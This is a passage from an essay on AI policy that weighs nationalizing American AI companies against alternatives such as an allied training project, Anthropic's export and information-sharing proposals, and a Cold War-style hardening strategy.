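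Trump described public stakes in AI companies as "almost a partnership with the American public". Masnick (2026) calls this hypocritical because Trump's party accuses its opponents of socialism, and notes that the administration had already taken stakes in Intel and US Steel. The money from such stakes might be welcome, but it wouldn't speed up the development of AGI.

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalization, in which the government owns the companies outright, and "soft" forms such as government stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that under either, officials would choose which companies and technical approaches to support, and that markets are better at discovering what works. He would deal with the problems of AI through broad taxes and general regulation. He also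 thinks government control would damage national competitiveness, so a reader who badly wants to stay ahead of China could take his article as a reason not to nationalize the companies.

The Manhattan Project was centralized and it worked, which makes it a counterexample to Thierer's argument. But it had only one product to make, and when its leaders couldn't tell which method of separating uranium would succeed, they paid for several at once. Thierer's argument is stronger where nobody knows what the product should look like. Central direction does less harm if researchers already know how to reach AGI and only need more chips.

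Anthropic wants a lead over China as much as the Commission does, but it does not ask for a government project. It wants the government to stop chip smuggling, close China's access to foreign data centres, punish distillation, and promote American AI abroad. It also wants officials to make it easier for American laboratories to share information about threats, which would give them some of the benefits of pooling without a merger. And it says the word "race" wrongly suggests that one side will win for good. Anthropic would lose its independence in a merger, so its preference for other methods is unsurprising. But its plan shows that one can accept most of the case for staying ahead and still leave the companies in private hands.

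### An allied project, or none

Belfield proposes a project in which the United States, allied governments and AI companies would carry out the largest training runs together at well-guarded sites. He argues that this would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by one country or by large technology companies. The project would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, absorb the remaining projects and finally reach agreements with adversaries. Access to scarce chips would give countries a reason to join.

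Aschenbrenner also wants allies, mainly for their researchers, factories and chip suppliers, though he adds that they could act as a check on how the United States used superintelligence. They could do that only if they had votes or could withhold something the project needed. In its work on international AGI projects, Forethought considers modeling one on Intelsat, the consortium that ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Members would invest and vote, and AGI would be treated as commercial infrastructure rather than as a weapon. But *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which collects this work, describes much of it as unfinished and says that Forethought doesn't plan to continue it.

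An allied project would do more than a national one to keep power out of one president's hands. But it would also give spies more governments to penetrate, and China might find it just as threatening. The bigger problem is that it could take too long to build. Belfield says that his institutions may take years or decades, which was a reasonable pace when he wrote in 2024, but they might still be in the pilot stage if superintelligence arrives around 2030.

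The "Rideout" strategy of Frelinger and Mueller doesn't require a government-led project. They would make the American AI industry hard to disable and develop defences against new weapons a rival's AI might produce. The strategy is inspired by the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Much of the work is ordinary for a government, such as protecting power supplies and buying weapons, and doesn't require officials to run a laboratory. The strategy also suits an industry spread over many sites better than a single cluster.

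An advocate of the race would say that no country can withstand a decisive advantage. If the first country to build superintelligence could disarm all the others, a hardened power grid would not protect the United States if it came second. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy makes sense if the advantage is large but survivable, but then there is also less need for a crash programme. If the advantage is decisive, their strategy fails, and the country has to choose between winning and an agreement that nobody builds the system. But in that case the American project would be building something that could overpower the American government, so the premise that most strongly supports a national project also makes it most important who controls that project.
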